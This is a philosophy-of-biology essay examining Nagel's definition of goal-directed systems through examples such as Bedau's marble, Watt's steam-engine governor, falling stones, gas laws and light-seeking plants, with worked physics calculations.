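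A defender of Nagel could reply that the marble is not the only thing that changed. Putting it into a creature surrounds it with nerves and muscles that keep the creature upright and can vary independently of the marble's position. Bedau's wording, "at least part of a goal-directed system", leaves open that the goal belongs to the creature, which a systems account could explain. He foresees this reply and answers that size and complexity aren't enough, since a solar system with many planets and moons could contain a simple equilibrium system without having any goal. But Nagel never claimed that they were enough. He required parts organised to compensate for one another's changes, and the creature's parts are organised this way, while the moons seem not to be.

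A fairer test would keep the whole creature and remove only the benefit. Suppose a walking machine outlives everyone who had a use for it and keeps correcting its balance as it crosses empty ground. Its staying upright no longer benefits anyone. If it is still goal-directed, then either goal-directedness does not require present value, or the past intentions of its builders make it goal-directed, as Bedau allows in his note. That allowance does not obviously cover the weapon that Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined. Nobody wanted or intended it to kill innocent people, and nobody benefits when it does, but it is natural to say that the weapon is directed to that result.

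Another difficulty is that Bedau gives no theory of value, which he admits he would need to explain why plants have interests and whirlpools don't. If the best explanation is that a plant repairs itself and adjusts its parts to one another, then value depends on organisation, and organisation would again explain goals, as it did for Nagel, but through value. If a thing's good depends instead on its natural end, the account risks being circular. Bedau replies that other theories of value are available, and that two concepts can help explain each other even if neither is more basic. He may be right, but Nagel set out to explain goals without relying on such notions, and Bedau accepts that his suggestion may mean giving up that aim.

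The value diagnosis accounts well for the sick animal, whose damaged kidneys hold its blood at 88.4 per cent water. If this lower level harms the animal, we have a reason to say it is not the animal's goal, however reliably the muscles restore it.

### Accepting the marble

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, reject the assumption, shared by everyone discussed so far, that the marble has no goal at all. They say a ball rolling down a funnel is "to some degree teleological" because it reaches the bottom wherever it starts and however it is knocked about.

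Babcock and McShea's reason is a general account they call field theory. A field, in their sense, is a physical structure that surrounds a smaller thing and influences it at every point inside. The field is the nutrient gradient for a bacterium climbing towards food, the sound from the ship for a homing torpedo, and the Earth's gravity for the ball in the funnel. Because the field is large, it can guide the smaller thing from many starting points (plasticity) and guide it again after a knock (persistence). Babcock and McShea treat plasticity and persistence as signs of goal-directedness, and the field as what explains them. They hold that the guidance always comes from outside. The bacterium needs its internal machinery, but nothing inside it indicates where the food lies until it meets the gradient.

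They illustrate the difference a field makes with a self-driving car that has no satellite navigation or sensors, only complete instructions for driving between a thousand starting points and a thousand destinations. The car cannot start anywhere else or recover if a pothole jolts it off its line, however sophisticated it looks. The ball in the funnel can reach the bottom from many starting points, even if it is knocked off course along the way.

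Babcock and McShea also think that a goal-directed thing must be able to deviate from the course its field sets. They call this capacity freedom and distinguish it by its source. A bacterium has lateral freedom because a grain of sand can knock it off course. Overlapping fields can also pull a thing in different directions, as when the wind blows a beach ball upstream. Autonomous freedom comes from fields inside the thing itself, and organisms have a lot of it. The ball in the funnel has plenty of lateral freedom, since bumps in the surface deflect it, but almost no autonomous freedom. In a tube that only just fits it, the ball can hardly deviate at all, and they conclude that it is no longer teleological.

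On this view, to have a direction is to be guided by a lawful field, so it doesn't matter that a law ties the bob's displacement to the force on it. The equilibrium problem doesn't arise, and the independence condition is unnecessary. Nagel's complaint that a concept that applies to nearly everything is superfluous remains, but it is weaker against a concept that comes in degrees. Every object has a temperature, and thermometers are still useful because objects have different temperatures.

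Babcock and McShea say that each type of freedom comes in degrees, but they don't say how to combine them into a single number like a thermometer reading. Ranking systems by lateral freedom alone gives an odd order, since on their account a ball in a funnel has more of it than a prisoner chained to a wall. The woodpecker can rank far above the marble only if autonomous freedom counts for most of the total, and autonomous freedom depends on how many levels of organisation a thing has inside it. The old question of what kind of complexity matters then becomes a question of how much. Babcock and McShea suggest that even the eye wall of a hurricane has some autonomous freedom, because the storm generates this structure, which in turn affects the whole storm. Someone who is sure that pendulums have no goals may well find goal-directedness harder to accept in a hurricane than in a marble.

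McShea and Babcock consider it a false dichotomy to assume that living things have goals and non-living things have none. The failure of so many attempts to draw a sharp line is some evidence that no such line exists, although we would expect the same failures if the line were just hard to find.

### Markers and mistakes

In *Mistakes in action* (*Biological Theory*, 2025), Hill, Oderberg and colleagues add two things they think Nagel left out of his formula for functions: that the system *acts* on its surroundings, and that its actions can be correct or mistaken. An action may be too early, too late, too strong or directed at the wrong object. They think Nagel came close to this when he described goal-directed behaviour as sometimes mistaken and in need of correction, but he never explained what those words meant.

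Hill and colleagues' main example is blood clotting, whose goal is to prevent dangerous blood loss when a vessel wall is damaged. Platelets, the cell fragments in blood that start the clot, respond to a short repeated sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that an injury normally exposes. They cannot detect the injury itself. Hill and colleagues call the sequence a *marker*, meaning a physical sign of something that calls for action, distinct from the thing itself. Feeding works similarly. An animal stops eating partly because its stomach is stretched. Food takes hours to nourish the tissues, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much.

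Markers make mistakes possible. Platelets can meet the same sequence on a fatty deposit in an uninjured artery, and the resulting clot blocks the artery. The chemistry is the same as in a useful clot, so we cannot tell from it alone that something has gone wrong. Hill and colleagues also point out that the sequence could have been different. Any marker would do if it led to clotting as reliably and promptly when a vessel was damaged, and a less reliable one would produce mistakes. In their view, the standard of correctness comes from what counts as effective action in the organism's surroundings, and biologists can study it by observation and experiment. They take no side on whether norms are ultimately part of nature.

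Gravity acts on the marble directly, with no marker in between, and there is nothing the marble could do by mistake. If it lodges in a dent halfway up the bowl, it has not misjudged where the bottom is. Similarly, putting a magnet to one side of a pendulum shifts where the bob comes to rest but doesn't fool the bob.

A creature with Bedau's marble organ uses the marble's position to tell whether it is upright. If the creature suddenly speeds up on level ground, the marble rolls towards the back of the bowl, just as it would if the creature had tipped backwards, and the creature leans forward to correct a tilt that isn't there. The creature has made a mistake, even though the marble has followed the same laws as always. A bare marble can't make mistakes, so this capacity for error explains what the organ adds more precisely than talk of benefit does.

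Hill and colleagues define a marker by its use to an organism, or to a part or group of organisms, so their definition does not cover a torpedo. But a torpedo that steers by engine noise will chase a noisy decoy, and it seems natural to call that a mistake too. If so, Nagel could borrow the idea and require that the system respond to a signal that can occur without the thing the goal is about. But it is hard to say what that thing is. The torpedo made a mistake if its goal was to reach the ship, but it succeeded if its goal was to reach the loudest noise in the water. Hill and colleagues settle this question for organisms largely by appealing to survival. For the torpedo, one would have to appeal to its builders' intentions, which Nagel had tried to do without.

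The possibility of error justifies the independence condition better than tidiness in choosing variables does. Injury and exposed collagen usually go together, but no law prevents the collagen sequence from appearing without an injury, so a clot can form by mistake. A pendulum bob's restoring force, by contrast, is fixed by its displacement, so the two cannot mismatch in this way. Independence is not enough, though, because the bob's angle and velocity are also independent, and nobody would call the bob mistaken for passing 10 degrees at the wrong speed.

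## A steam-engine governor: laws of nature and the arrangement of parts

Nagel needed a condition that excludes the pendulum but not systems that regulate themselves reliably. He therefore asked whether two variables are linked by a law of nature or by the way somebody has assembled the parts. He illustrated the difference with the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the late 1780s.

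### How the governor works

When workers in a mill disconnect some of the looms, the steam engine has less to drive and speeds up. When they reconnect the looms, it slows down. The governor corrects for both. A belt from the engine turns an upright spindle, and two arms hang from a hinge near the top of the spindle, each with a heavy ball on its end. As the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster, the balls swing farther out, and the arms lift a collar that slides on the spindle. A lever connected to the collar then partly closes a valve in the steam pipe, so the engine gets less steam. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. Tugby calls this arguably one of the first negative feedback mechanisms.

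An ideal governor, with weightless arms and no friction, is simple enough to calculate. Let each arm have length ℓ and make an angle φ with the spindle, which turns at ω radians per second (a full turn is about 6.28 radians). The arm pulls on its ball with a force T. The upward part of T carries the ball's weight, and the inward part keeps the ball moving in a circle of radius ℓ sin φ:

T cos φ = mg

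T sin φ = mω²ℓ sin φ

The second equation gives T = mω²ℓ, and putting this into the first gives

cos φ = g / (ℓω²)

The mass of the ball has dropped out. For arms 0.3 metres long the results are:

| Spindle speed (radians per second) | Turns per minute | Angle of the arms | Depth of the balls below the hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 25° | 27 cm |
| 7 | 67 | 48° | 20 cm |
| 8 | 76 | 59° | 15 cm |

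Below about 5.7 radians per second, the right-hand side of the equation is greater than 1, so no angle satisfies it and the arms hang straight down.

Suppose the belt turns the spindle at the same speed as the engine, and a fitter sets the valve to be fully open when the arms are at 25 degrees and shut when they are at 59. The engine then settles between 6 and 8 radians per second, unless the load is too heavy for it even with the valve fully open. Where it settles depends on the load. A heavier load needs more steam, and the valve opens wider only when the engine slows and the arms drop, so a heavily loaded engine settles nearer 6 and an idle one nearer 8. The goal therefore has to be a band of speeds, like the band from 89 to 91 per cent in the model of the blood.

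Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old farm machinery, explains that governors with springs regulate more sensitively if their speed range is narrow, but the engine is then more likely to "hunt", meaning that its speed keeps fluctuating. A shorter, stiffer spring with a broader range reduces hunting. Replacing a spring can therefore change how well an engine holds its speed, even though the laws of mechanics stay the same.

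### Nagel's argument

In the 1977 passage that Bedau quotes, Nagel considers a governor disconnected from its engine. The engine can then run at any speed with the governor's arms at any spread, because "there are no known laws of nature" that make the spread depend on the engine's speed in those circumstances. Connecting the governor to the engine with a belt makes the two variables vary together.

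Nagel then conceded that if the relations between the governor's behaviour and the engine's speed belonged to the laws of nature, "that system could no longer be so characterized", meaning as goal-directed.

The argument needs an exact criterion if it is to give definite verdicts. Let X and Y be two variables, each with a range of values, and let L be a set of laws. X and Y are independent relative to L if, for every value x in the range of X and every value y in the range of Y, the statement

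X = x and Y = y at the same moment

is consistent with L. The facts of construction, which we can call K, stay out of the test. They include which parts there are, what shapes and sizes they have, and how they fit together. A link between X and Y is due to construction if L alone permits every pair of values, but L and K together do not.

Suppes's *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* (1980) describes the ranges as those normal for the variables, so for the governor we can ignore speeds that would burst the flywheel. The criterion also can't be applied until somebody specifies the laws L, and Nagel specified those known at the time.

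### What mechanics fixes and what the coupling fixes

The sizes of the pulleys determine how fast the spindle turns at a given engine speed. The equation for cos φ gives the angle at which the arms settle at that spindle speed. The lever determines how far the valve opens at that angle, and so how much steam the engine receives. If the pulleys make the spindle turn twice as fast as the engine, the arms reach 48 degrees when the engine turns at 3.5 radians per second instead of 7.

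A fitter could connect the lever the wrong way round, so that the valve opens as the arms spread. If the engine sped up, it would get more steam and speed up further, until it reached some limit or broke. Every part would obey the same laws as in a properly assembled engine. This supports Nagel's view that an engine holds its speed because of how somebody put it together.

But Nagel chose two variables on opposite sides of the belt. The speed of the *spindle* and the spread of the arms are on the same side, so taking off the belt doesn't make them independent. At 7 radians per second the arms settle at 48 degrees, whether the engine turns the spindle or a child cranks it. To make the speed and the spread independent, someone would have to take the arms off. The whirling arms are a kind of pendulum, and gravity relates their angle to their speed, much as it relates a swinging bob's angle to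 the force pulling it back.

Even this step depends on more than the laws of nature, because the equation contains the length of the arms and g, the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the same arms would spread to 81 degrees at 6 radians per second.

The equation also gives only the angle at which the arms *settle*. If the looms stop suddenly, the engine speeds up before the arms have finished moving outward, and a person can briefly hold the arms down by hand. So at a single moment, even a hitched governor can have any spread at any speed. Nagel's contrast between the hitched and the unhitched governor makes sense only for the values at which the variables settle.

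### Woodfield's objection and Nagel's reply

The governor illustrates Woodfield's point that a goal-directed system needs a dependable link between deflection and restoration. If the arms could settle at either 25 or 59 degrees at the same engine speed, the engine would sometimes get full steam and sometimes none, and it would not hold a steady speed.

Nagel's revised condition makes an exception for links that the system itself brings about. We therefore set aside what the belt and lever do and ask whether anything else links the arms to the engine. Nothing else does, so the governor meets the condition. In the exact criterion, this means testing the pair against L without K.

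The reply answers Woodfield, because a link can be perfectly dependable without being a law. But it makes the definition depend on the distinction between laws of nature and the way a system is built. Nagel knew this, and Bedau notes that Nagel defended the revised condition against critics who objected to distinguishing laws of nature from laws that hold only for specialised structures.

Nagel's concession is harder to accept. Imagine a universe in which a turning engine makes any nearby pair of hanging arms spread, by a law as general as gravitation. A mill owner there needs no belt, only a lever from the arms to the valve. Her engine holds its speed through the same changes of load as Watt's did, but Nagel's concession implies that it has no goal, because a law ties the arms' spread to the engine's speed. It seems odd that an engine should lose its goal because a law has replaced a belt.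 Babcock and McShea, who think that lawful fields give things their direction, would see no reason for the engine to lose its goal.

Nagel could answer that the lever is still a matter of construction, so the laws alone would not make the valve's opening depend on the engine's speed. The engine would then still count as goal-directed, but only because the variables had changed, since his concession was about the governor's behaviour and the engine's speed. With the valve's opening as the variable instead, the concession would apply only if laws replaced every part of the coupling, including the lever.

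### The broken bowl

Bedau objects that the marble still counts as goal-directed under the revised condition. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, the marble no longer returns to the bottom when pushed away, so its return also depends on how the parts of its system are arranged. If we may set aside the belt when we test the governor, we may set aside the bowl when we test the marble, and then the marble's displacement is no longer linked to a restoring force. He thinks the same is true of every other equilibrium system, since we can dismantle any of them.

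The exact criterion bears him out. In a shallow round bowl whose surface has a radius of curvature R, a marble of mass m at a small distance x from the bottom feels a force of about

F = −mgx/R

For a ten-gram marble five centimetres from the bottom, the restoring force is about 0.01 newtons if R is half a metre, 0.005 newtons if R is a metre, and zero on a flat table. R is a fact about the bowl, so it belongs to K. Without R, the laws permit a range of forces at the same distance, so the marble's displacement and restoring force are independent relative to L. The case against the pendulum in the previous section relied in the same way on the geometry of its string.

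Tugby presents Nagel's side differently. He writes that the variables for the ball's displacement and restoring forces are not independent, because the laws of motion fix both. But he also observes that a ball taken out of its bowl will not return to the bottom. If removing the bowl ends the connection between displacement and restoring forces, the laws of motion do not fix the forces by themselves.

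A defender of Nagel might still see a difference between taking off a belt and breaking a bowl. Without the belt, the engine's speed and the arms' spread can each vary without the other, but breaking the bowl leaves only the marble, with no second part that has a state of its own. This defense brings back Nagel's 1961 rule that the state variables belong to different parts of the system, which the marble does not satisfy.

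A block on a spring, however, meets every condition that Nagel set, yet it seems to have no more of a goal than a pendulum. Suppose the block sits on an oiled table, and the spring is screwed to the wall at one end and has a hook at the other. Before anyone hooks the block on, it can be anywhere on the table, and the spring can have any length within its limits. No law connects the two. Once someone has hooked it on, the block's position determines the spring's length. If someone then pulls the block aside and lets go, it slides back and forth until it rests where it started, even if it is pushed on the way. The block and spring are separate parts whose variables are independent relative to the laws of nature, and construction ties them together.

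Tugby suggests that negative feedback could realise Nagel's formal condition, and leaves open whether other mechanisms could too. The block and spring seem to be one. A defender of the condition could therefore require feedback as well. But an engineer can also describe the block's motion as a feedback loop, with the displacement as the error and the spring's pull as the correction. Tugby mentions that feedback systems have something resembling a detector, and the defender would have to explain why the governor's arms count as one and a spring does not.

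The difference might lie instead in the source of the energy. Whoever pulls the block aside supplies the energy that brings it back. In the engine, the boiler supplies the energy, and the arms need only enough force to move a valve. The woodpecker and the kidneys also draw on a separate supply of energy. But if that is the difference, the independence of their variables does not distinguish these systems from the block.

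### What makes a regularity a law

The broken bowl is a problem even if the line between law and construction is clear. Whether it is clear depends on what a law is, and philosophers disagree about that.

On a regularity account, laws are patterns in what happens. In the version Tugby describes, which goes back to David Hume, the world is a mosaic of separate qualities and nothing deeper explains its patterns. The simplest version counts every general pattern without exceptions as a law. Suppose every governor in the history of the universe happened to be connected to an engine, with pulleys of the same proportions. "In every governor, the spread settles according to the engine's speed" would then be true without exception. That would make it a law, so by Nagel's concession no governor would be goal-directed. If a single mechanic somewhere took off a belt, the pattern would have an exception,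 and all the other governors would be goal-directed. This contradicts the system-property view, on which goal-directedness is what Tugby calls a "here-and-now" property that depends on a system's own organisation.

A more careful regularity theorist counts as laws only the generalisations that belong to the simplest and most informative summary of everything that happens. Mechanics belongs in the summary because a few equations cover brass balls, tides and moons. A separate entry about governors would lengthen the summary and add almost nothing, since their behaviour follows from mechanics and a description of how people build them. So the relation between the spread of the balls and engine speed is not a law, even if nobody ever takes off a belt. This gives Nagel the distinction he needs, although it may be unclear for generalisations that are fairly broad and fairly useful.

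Other philosophers hold that laws are necessary. On one such account, things behave lawfully because of powers that belong to their nature. Tugby gives the example of mass, which scientists often define by its gravitational and inertial powers. If that definition captures what mass is, nothing with mass could fail to gravitate. But the nature of brass does not require that a brass part be connected to a belt. This account therefore sharply separates the laws in L from the details of construction in K, because only those details could have been otherwise.

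On either account, the bowl's shape and the governor's belt belong to how the systems are built, not to the laws of nature. The bowl's curvature has no place in the simplest summary of the universe, and nothing in the nature of china makes a bowl curve.

Tugby's own theory creates a further difficulty, because he thinks many cases of goal-directedness depend on irreducible powers directed at ends. Suppose an engine with a governor had such a power, as a whole, to hold its speed. Holding its speed would then follow from its nature, as gravitating follows from having mass, and the connection between governor and engine would look like a law for things of that kind. The engine would therefore have a goal according to Tugby's theory, but the same power would rule out a goal under Nagel's concession. Nagel would presumably reply that the power of the whole comes from the parts and their arrangement,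 so it is not irreducible.

We can also draw the line without first deciding what laws are. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, says that a biologist who calls himself a mechanist probably means that a living body contains only constituents that do or might occur in non-living things, and that one could deduce its characteristic behaviour from its structure, its components and the laws that these materials would obey in isolation or in non-living combinations. We can turn the laws in this last condition into a test by letting L contain only the laws that materials obey whatever they are part of. A brass ball on a shelf still has weight and inertia, but its height does not depend on the speed of any engine. By this test, the link between the governor and the engine comes from how the parts are arranged. So does the marble's return, because marbles and china obey the same laws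 outside a bowl.

### Whether physiology has laws

Physiologists look for real regularities like the kidney rule in the blood model. They expect these to hold for animals nobody has examined and drinks no animal has taken, so the regularities are lawlike.

If the model's rules are also laws of nature, Nagel's standard example fails his own definition. Within the organs' limits, the rules allow only one muscle rate for each kidney rate, so the two rates would no longer be independent relative to L, and the system that regulates the blood would have no goal. The governor would still have one, since hardly anyone thinks the rules of steam engines are laws of nature. The more widespread and dependable a regulating mechanism is, the stronger the case would be for counting its rules as laws, and the weaker the case for saying it has a goal.

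Nagel can avoid this result by denying, with good reason, that such regularities are laws of nature. The regularities hold only where organs of the right kind have evolved. They fail in sick animals, as in the model when the kidneys stick at 2.4 points an hour. Evolution could presumably have produced mammals that keep slightly more or less water in their blood. In this respect an animal's organs are like the engine's belt, though they grow rather than being installed. If so, the regularities of physiology belong to K, and the blood passes the test.

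But this answer assumes that physiological regularities follow from more general laws and the arrangement of an animal's parts. The organismic biologists whom Nagel discussed in 1961 rejected this assumption. According to Suppes's *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, they held that the concepts and laws of physics and chemistry cannot account for biological processes. Nagel did not expect a full reduction either, but he denied that they had established the absolute autonomy of biology, and he left open how much of biology physical and chemical laws would explain. Half a century later, Suppes found that biologists were using physics far more, but he still saw no prospect of a complete reduction.

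The behaviour of a kidney may follow from chemistry and anatomy even if nobody can carry out the deduction, so the lack of a complete reduction does not by itself show that living things obey extra laws. But if some regularity in animals really did not follow from the laws of their materials and the arrangement of their parts, it would need a law of its own. That law would belong in L, and if it linked the kidneys to the muscles, the blood would fail the independence condition.

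This reverses Russell's view that mechanism cannot explain how living things are goal-directed. On Nagel's definition, an organism's regulation is goal-directed only if the links between its parts come from their arrangement, which is roughly what Broad's mechanist believes about all of an organism's behaviour. A physiologist who has found a regularity but not the mechanism behind it may be unable to tell whether it is a law of nature or a result of how the parts are arranged. If so, she cannot yet apply Nagel's definition, even if she can predict exactly what the animal will do.

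## Falling stones and rising smoke: whether discoveries change what is goal-directed

Before Newton, scholars commonly thought that falling stones and rising smoke had goals. According to the doctrine of natural places, which goes back to Aristotle, a stone falls because its place is at the centre of the universe, and smoke rises because its place is higher up.

In the second book of his *Physics*, Aristotle argued that winter rain is too regular to be a coincidence, and that whatever is not a coincidence must be for an end. He added that when a series of steps has a completion, the earlier steps are for the sake of it. Stones fall regularly and their fall has a completion, so both arguments cover them. But the argument from regularity overlooks that something can happen regularly because of a law and for no end. The argument from completion treats every endpoint as a goal, which is the confusion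 Mayr complained about.

Nagel brought up the stones and the smoke in 1961, in reply to people who thought biology special because it studies goal-directed systems. Suppes quotes the passage in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*. People had called some systems teleological but stopped as physics improved. Nagel therefore thought it an open question whether today's distinction between goal-directed systems and others "invariably has an identifiable objective basis", by which he meant a difference in how the systems are organised. He also suggested that the same system may often fit either class, depending on the assumptions used to analyse it.

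The history alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Naturalists once classed whales as fish, but that doesn't show that the difference between fish and mammals has no objective basis. They overlooked or underrated some facts about whales. So we have to ask what the scholars of 1300 got wrong about stones and smoke.

Smoke rises because it is hot and therefore lighter than the surrounding air, which sinks and pushes it up. It stops rising once it has cooled, and it falls in a vessel without air, so "up" was never its natural place. The universe also has no centre for a stone to move towards, and a stone released near the Moon falls to the Moon. The theory that both had goals was false. Physicists did not need Nagel's independence condition to reject it, so this episode is weak evidence about what would happen if they discovered a law linking an animal's variables.

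Some think the stone still has a direction in Newton's physics. Tugby reports that many scholars think Aristotle held that all causal powers are directed at ends, and he argues that one can accept such powers without the rest of Aristotle's physics. The stone's mass would then still direct it, but towards other masses rather than a fixed centre. Every body with mass has that power, though, so something more must distinguish a woodpecker from a stone.

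### What "known laws" might mean

Falling stones matter more for Nagel's 1977 definition, because its independence condition includes the word "known". Suppes calls this wording an honest admission about the state of science but doesn't say what Nagel was admitting, which could be at least three things.

One claim is that discoveries change only our judgements about what is goal-directed. If so, a stone in 1300 had no goal, and the scholars who thought it had one were mistaken (assuming that people today are right). An organism whose mechanism nobody knows either has a goal already or doesn't, and research can only reveal which. The claim leaves open what makes something goal-directed. Mayr could accept it, since he thought the answer was an evolved program, and so could Bedau, who thinks it is partly a matter of value. On Bedau's view, the scholars were wrong about the stone's interests,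 because stones can't be better or worse off.

Another possibility is that "goal-directed" is short for "goal-directed relative to a body of knowledge", much as "moving" is short for "moving relative to something". The stone could then be goal-directed relative to the physics of 1300 but not relative to ours, and the two claims would be consistent. Similarly, an organism could be goal-directed relative to today's biology but not relative to the next century's. Strictly speaking, no discovery would make the organism lose its goal, because it would still be goal-directed relative to today's biology.

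Bedau objects to making goals depend on human *interest* because some forms of life may never be discovered, and they have goals even though nobody is interested in them. This objection does not defeat the relative claim. Whether a given set of laws links a creature's variables or leaves them free does not depend on anyone having discovered the creature.

A more serious problem is that the fewer laws people know, the more systems pass the test, because people can rule out fewer combinations of values. For someone who knew no laws at all, every plastic and persistent system would be goal-directed, including the marble in the bowl.

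The relative claim also fits the stone badly, although the stone seems to be its best example. Scholars in 1300 regarded the doctrine of natural places as a general truth about heavy bodies, linking where a body is to the direction in which it tends. They gave the stone a goal *because* of this supposed law. Nagel's condition treats such a law as a reason to deny the stone a goal. So a scholar who had applied Nagel's definition to the physics of his own day would probably have concluded that the stone wasn't goal-directed. ("Known" would also have to mean "accepted", since nobody can know a false doctrine.)

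The remaining view is that goal-directedness depends on the laws that actually hold, whether or not anyone knows them. Gravitation acted on stones in 1300, so if it means that they have no goal today, they had none then either. Likewise, an organism with an unknown mechanism already is or isn't goal-directed, even if biologists can't yet tell which. This view agrees with the claim that only our judgements change, but adds an account of what the unchanging fact depends on. Its drawback is that nobody can be quite certain that a system is goal-directed, because an undiscovered law might link its variables.

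Nagel's wording gives some support to both views. In 1961 he wrote that people classify systems "in relation to one body of knowledge", which suggests the relative claim. But he also wrote that the knowledge had improved, which is a reason to prefer the later classification, whereas the relative claim makes neither classification better. The system-property view is a reason to use the true laws, since what physicists know is no part of how a kidney is organised. The word "known" then belongs to the evidence for calling something goal-directed and not to the definition. This also makes better sense of the honest admission, because there would be nothing to admit if the term meant something relative to knowledge, but people can admit that their evidence is incomplete.

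### Laws about one moment and laws about the next

Whichever claim is right, most discoveries can't make a system fail the independence condition, because the condition concerns only the values that variables can have at the *same* moment. Laws of succession, which relate the state at one moment to the state at a later one, don't restrict those values. Only a law of coexistence, which relates values at a single moment, can rule out combinations that the condition requires.

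Galileo's law of fall shows what a law of succession leaves open. If a stone is at height h and moving upwards at speed v, then after t seconds, ignoring the air, its height is

h + vt − ½gt²

Suppose the stone is 20 metres above the ground. One second later it will be at 15.1 metres if it is momentarily at rest now, 20.1 metres if it is moving upwards at 5 metres a second, and 5.1 metres if it is moving downwards at 10 metres a second. The law, like the pendulum's equation of motion, gives a different future for each combination of height and speed but rules out none of them, so discovering it does not make height and speed dependent on each other.

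The gas law is a law of coexistence. It relates the pressure P of a gas, its volume V, its amount n in moles and its absolute temperature T:

PV = nRT

The gas constant, R, is 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin for every gas thin enough to obey the ideal gas law. Suppose a closed cylinder holds one mole of air, about 29 grams, at 300 kelvin (27 °C). The pressure is about 100 kilopascals, roughly that of the atmosphere, when the volume is 25 litres, and about 200 kilopascals when it is 12.5 litres. Once the gas has settled, it cannot have a pressure of 100 kilopascals at 12.5 litres unless somebody cools it or lets some out.

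Suppose a sliding piston now closes the cylinder, and the piston's weight and the outside air together press down with 200 kilopascals. The piston settles where the gas takes up about 12.5 litres. If someone slowly pushes it down to 10 litres, the pressure rises to about 250 kilopascals and drives the piston back up. If someone pulls it up to 15 litres, the pressure drops to about 166 kilopascals and the piston sinks. The cylinder is therefore plastic and persistent.

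An investigator in 1600, who knew of no law connecting volume and pressure, would have had to say that the cylinder met Nagel's condition. After Robert Boyle published the relation between the two at a fixed temperature in 1662, the cylinder no longer met it, though nothing inside any cylinder had changed. If the condition is relative to the laws known at the time, both verdicts are correct. If it depends on the true laws, the investigator of 1600 was wrong, though she couldn't have known it. The example isn't Nagel's, but his wording raises a worry about discoveries of this kind.

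The gas law is also a cleaner example than the stone. The pull on a stone at a given distance from the Earth's centre depends on the Earth's mass, which is a fact about how matter happens to be arranged, not a law. If we may set such facts aside, as Nagel did with the governor's belt, the stone's position and the pull on it can be independent again. The gas law does not depend on any such fact if all four quantities count as variables. If temperature and amount count as part of the set-up instead, the difficulty of the broken bowl returns.

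Sorting laws into these two kinds takes care, because Newton's second law relates force, mass and acceleration at one moment, but physicists also use it to predict what happens later. If rates of change count as variables, the blood example raises a difficulty too. Matter is conserved, so the rates at which the animal drinks, its kidneys remove water and its muscles release it together fix how fast the amount of water in the blood changes. Nobody would deny the animal a goal for that reason. To rule out a goal, a law would have to link the deviation, such as blood that is too wet, to the correction made by the organs.

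Physicists know laws that restrict what separate things can do at the same moment. Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle of 1925, for instance, forbids two electrons in an atom from being in exactly the same state. Whatever biologists discover in the future, they can already rule out many such laws connecting kidneys and muscles, because a true law cannot forbid a combination that somebody has observed. If one animal's kidneys fail while its muscles go on responding normally, no exceptionless law ties the two rates together in animals of that kind.

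Such observations count against a law only if the other variables in the law are held fixed. Two 25-litre cylinders can contain air at different pressures without refuting the gas law, because one may be hotter. Still, each experiment that varies one variable without the other under the right conditions makes a later discovery less likely to link them. Discoveries are most likely to change classifications that rely on variables nobody has ever varied separately.

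### A plant that bends towards light

Many discoveries about organisms concern mechanisms, and these do not seem to change what the organisms' goals are. Charles Darwin and his son Francis reported in 1880 that grass seedlings bend towards a lamp, but not if an opaque cap covers the tip. In the late 1920s the Dutch botanist Frits Went collected a growth substance, later named auxin, from the tips of oat seedlings. Light from one side leads to more auxin on the shaded side of the shoot. The cells there lengthen faster, so the shoot curves towards the light.

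People still describe the shoot as growing towards the light. According to the *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, Nagel spoke of goal-directed processes in plants in his 1977 lectures, half a century after Went's work. Why did people stop attributing a goal to the stone once physicists explained its fall, but not to the plant once botanists explained its bending?

The experiments suggest an answer, though Nagel didn't give it. In the plant, the deviation is the angle between the shoot and the light, and the correction is the difference in growth between the shoot's two sides. When the Darwins capped seedlings, the deviation remained but no correction followed. Went made seedlings bend without any light by cutting off their tips and placing a block of jelly containing the substance on one side. The experiments that uncovered the mechanism therefore also showed that no law of nature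 ties the deviation to the correction, which on Nagel's definition strengthened the case for calling the plant goal-directed.

No similar experiment is possible with the stone, since no cap can shield it from gravity. One could imagine removing the Earth, and the problem of the broken bowl shows that Nagel has no easy way to disallow this. But the plant has parts between the light and the bending that an experimenter can block or replace one at a time, and the stone doesn't. This is a real difference in organisation, of the kind Nagel wondered about in 1961, even if his condition doesn't capture it precisely.

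The stone also behaves differently from a growing shoot, as a scholar in 1300 could have seen. A stone that lands on a ledge stays there, whereas a shoot that meets an obstacle can keep growing and bend past it.

Explaining where organisms come from hasn't removed the language of ends either. Early in the nineteenth century, William Paley pointed to the functional design of the eye. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, describes natural selection as a mechanistic process that accounts for end-directed structures and processes in living things, but he still considers teleological explanations indispensable in biology. On his view, the eye is still end-directed, and its evolution explains why.

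Some discoveries about a system's mechanism overturn a description of it in terms of goals, if that description implies something about the mechanism. Okasha gives the example of *Portia* spiders, which make long detours to reach their prey and lose sight of it on the way. They appear to study the ground and plan a route. Experiments showed that the spider follows a simple rule about the horizontal lines in its field of view, which happens to lead it to the prey by the most direct path. Given this finding, explaining the detour by the spider's beliefs and desires would be a mistake.

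Nagel's definition isn't affected, because it doesn't require planning, and the spider still reaches its prey from different positions. But if goal-directedness requires an inner representation of the goal, as Okasha suggests, the discoveries that matter are about what happens inside an organism. If botanists established that nothing in a shoot represents the light as something to reach, they would show that its bending is not goal-directed, even if they found no new law of nature.

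### Mechanics written in terms of an end

Physicists can also state the laws of motion in words that suggest a goal. In the seventeenth century, Pierre de Fermat described light as taking the path of least time, and in the mid-eighteenth, Pierre Louis Maupertuis proposed a "law of least action" for mechanics. *The Teleological Function* counts both, and William Rowan Hamilton's later principle, as teleological theories because each starts from an end result.

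A thrown ball shows how Hamilton's principle works. Suppose someone throws a one-kilogram ball straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later. The *action* of a path is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over the whole flight:

S = ∫ (½mv² − mgh) dt

Many imaginary paths begin and end in the hand at the right times. The table compares five, each of which is the real path scaled to a different height.

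| Highest point (metres) | Action (joule-seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2.45 | −24 |
| 4.9 | −32 |
| 7.35 | −24 |
| 9.8 | 0 |

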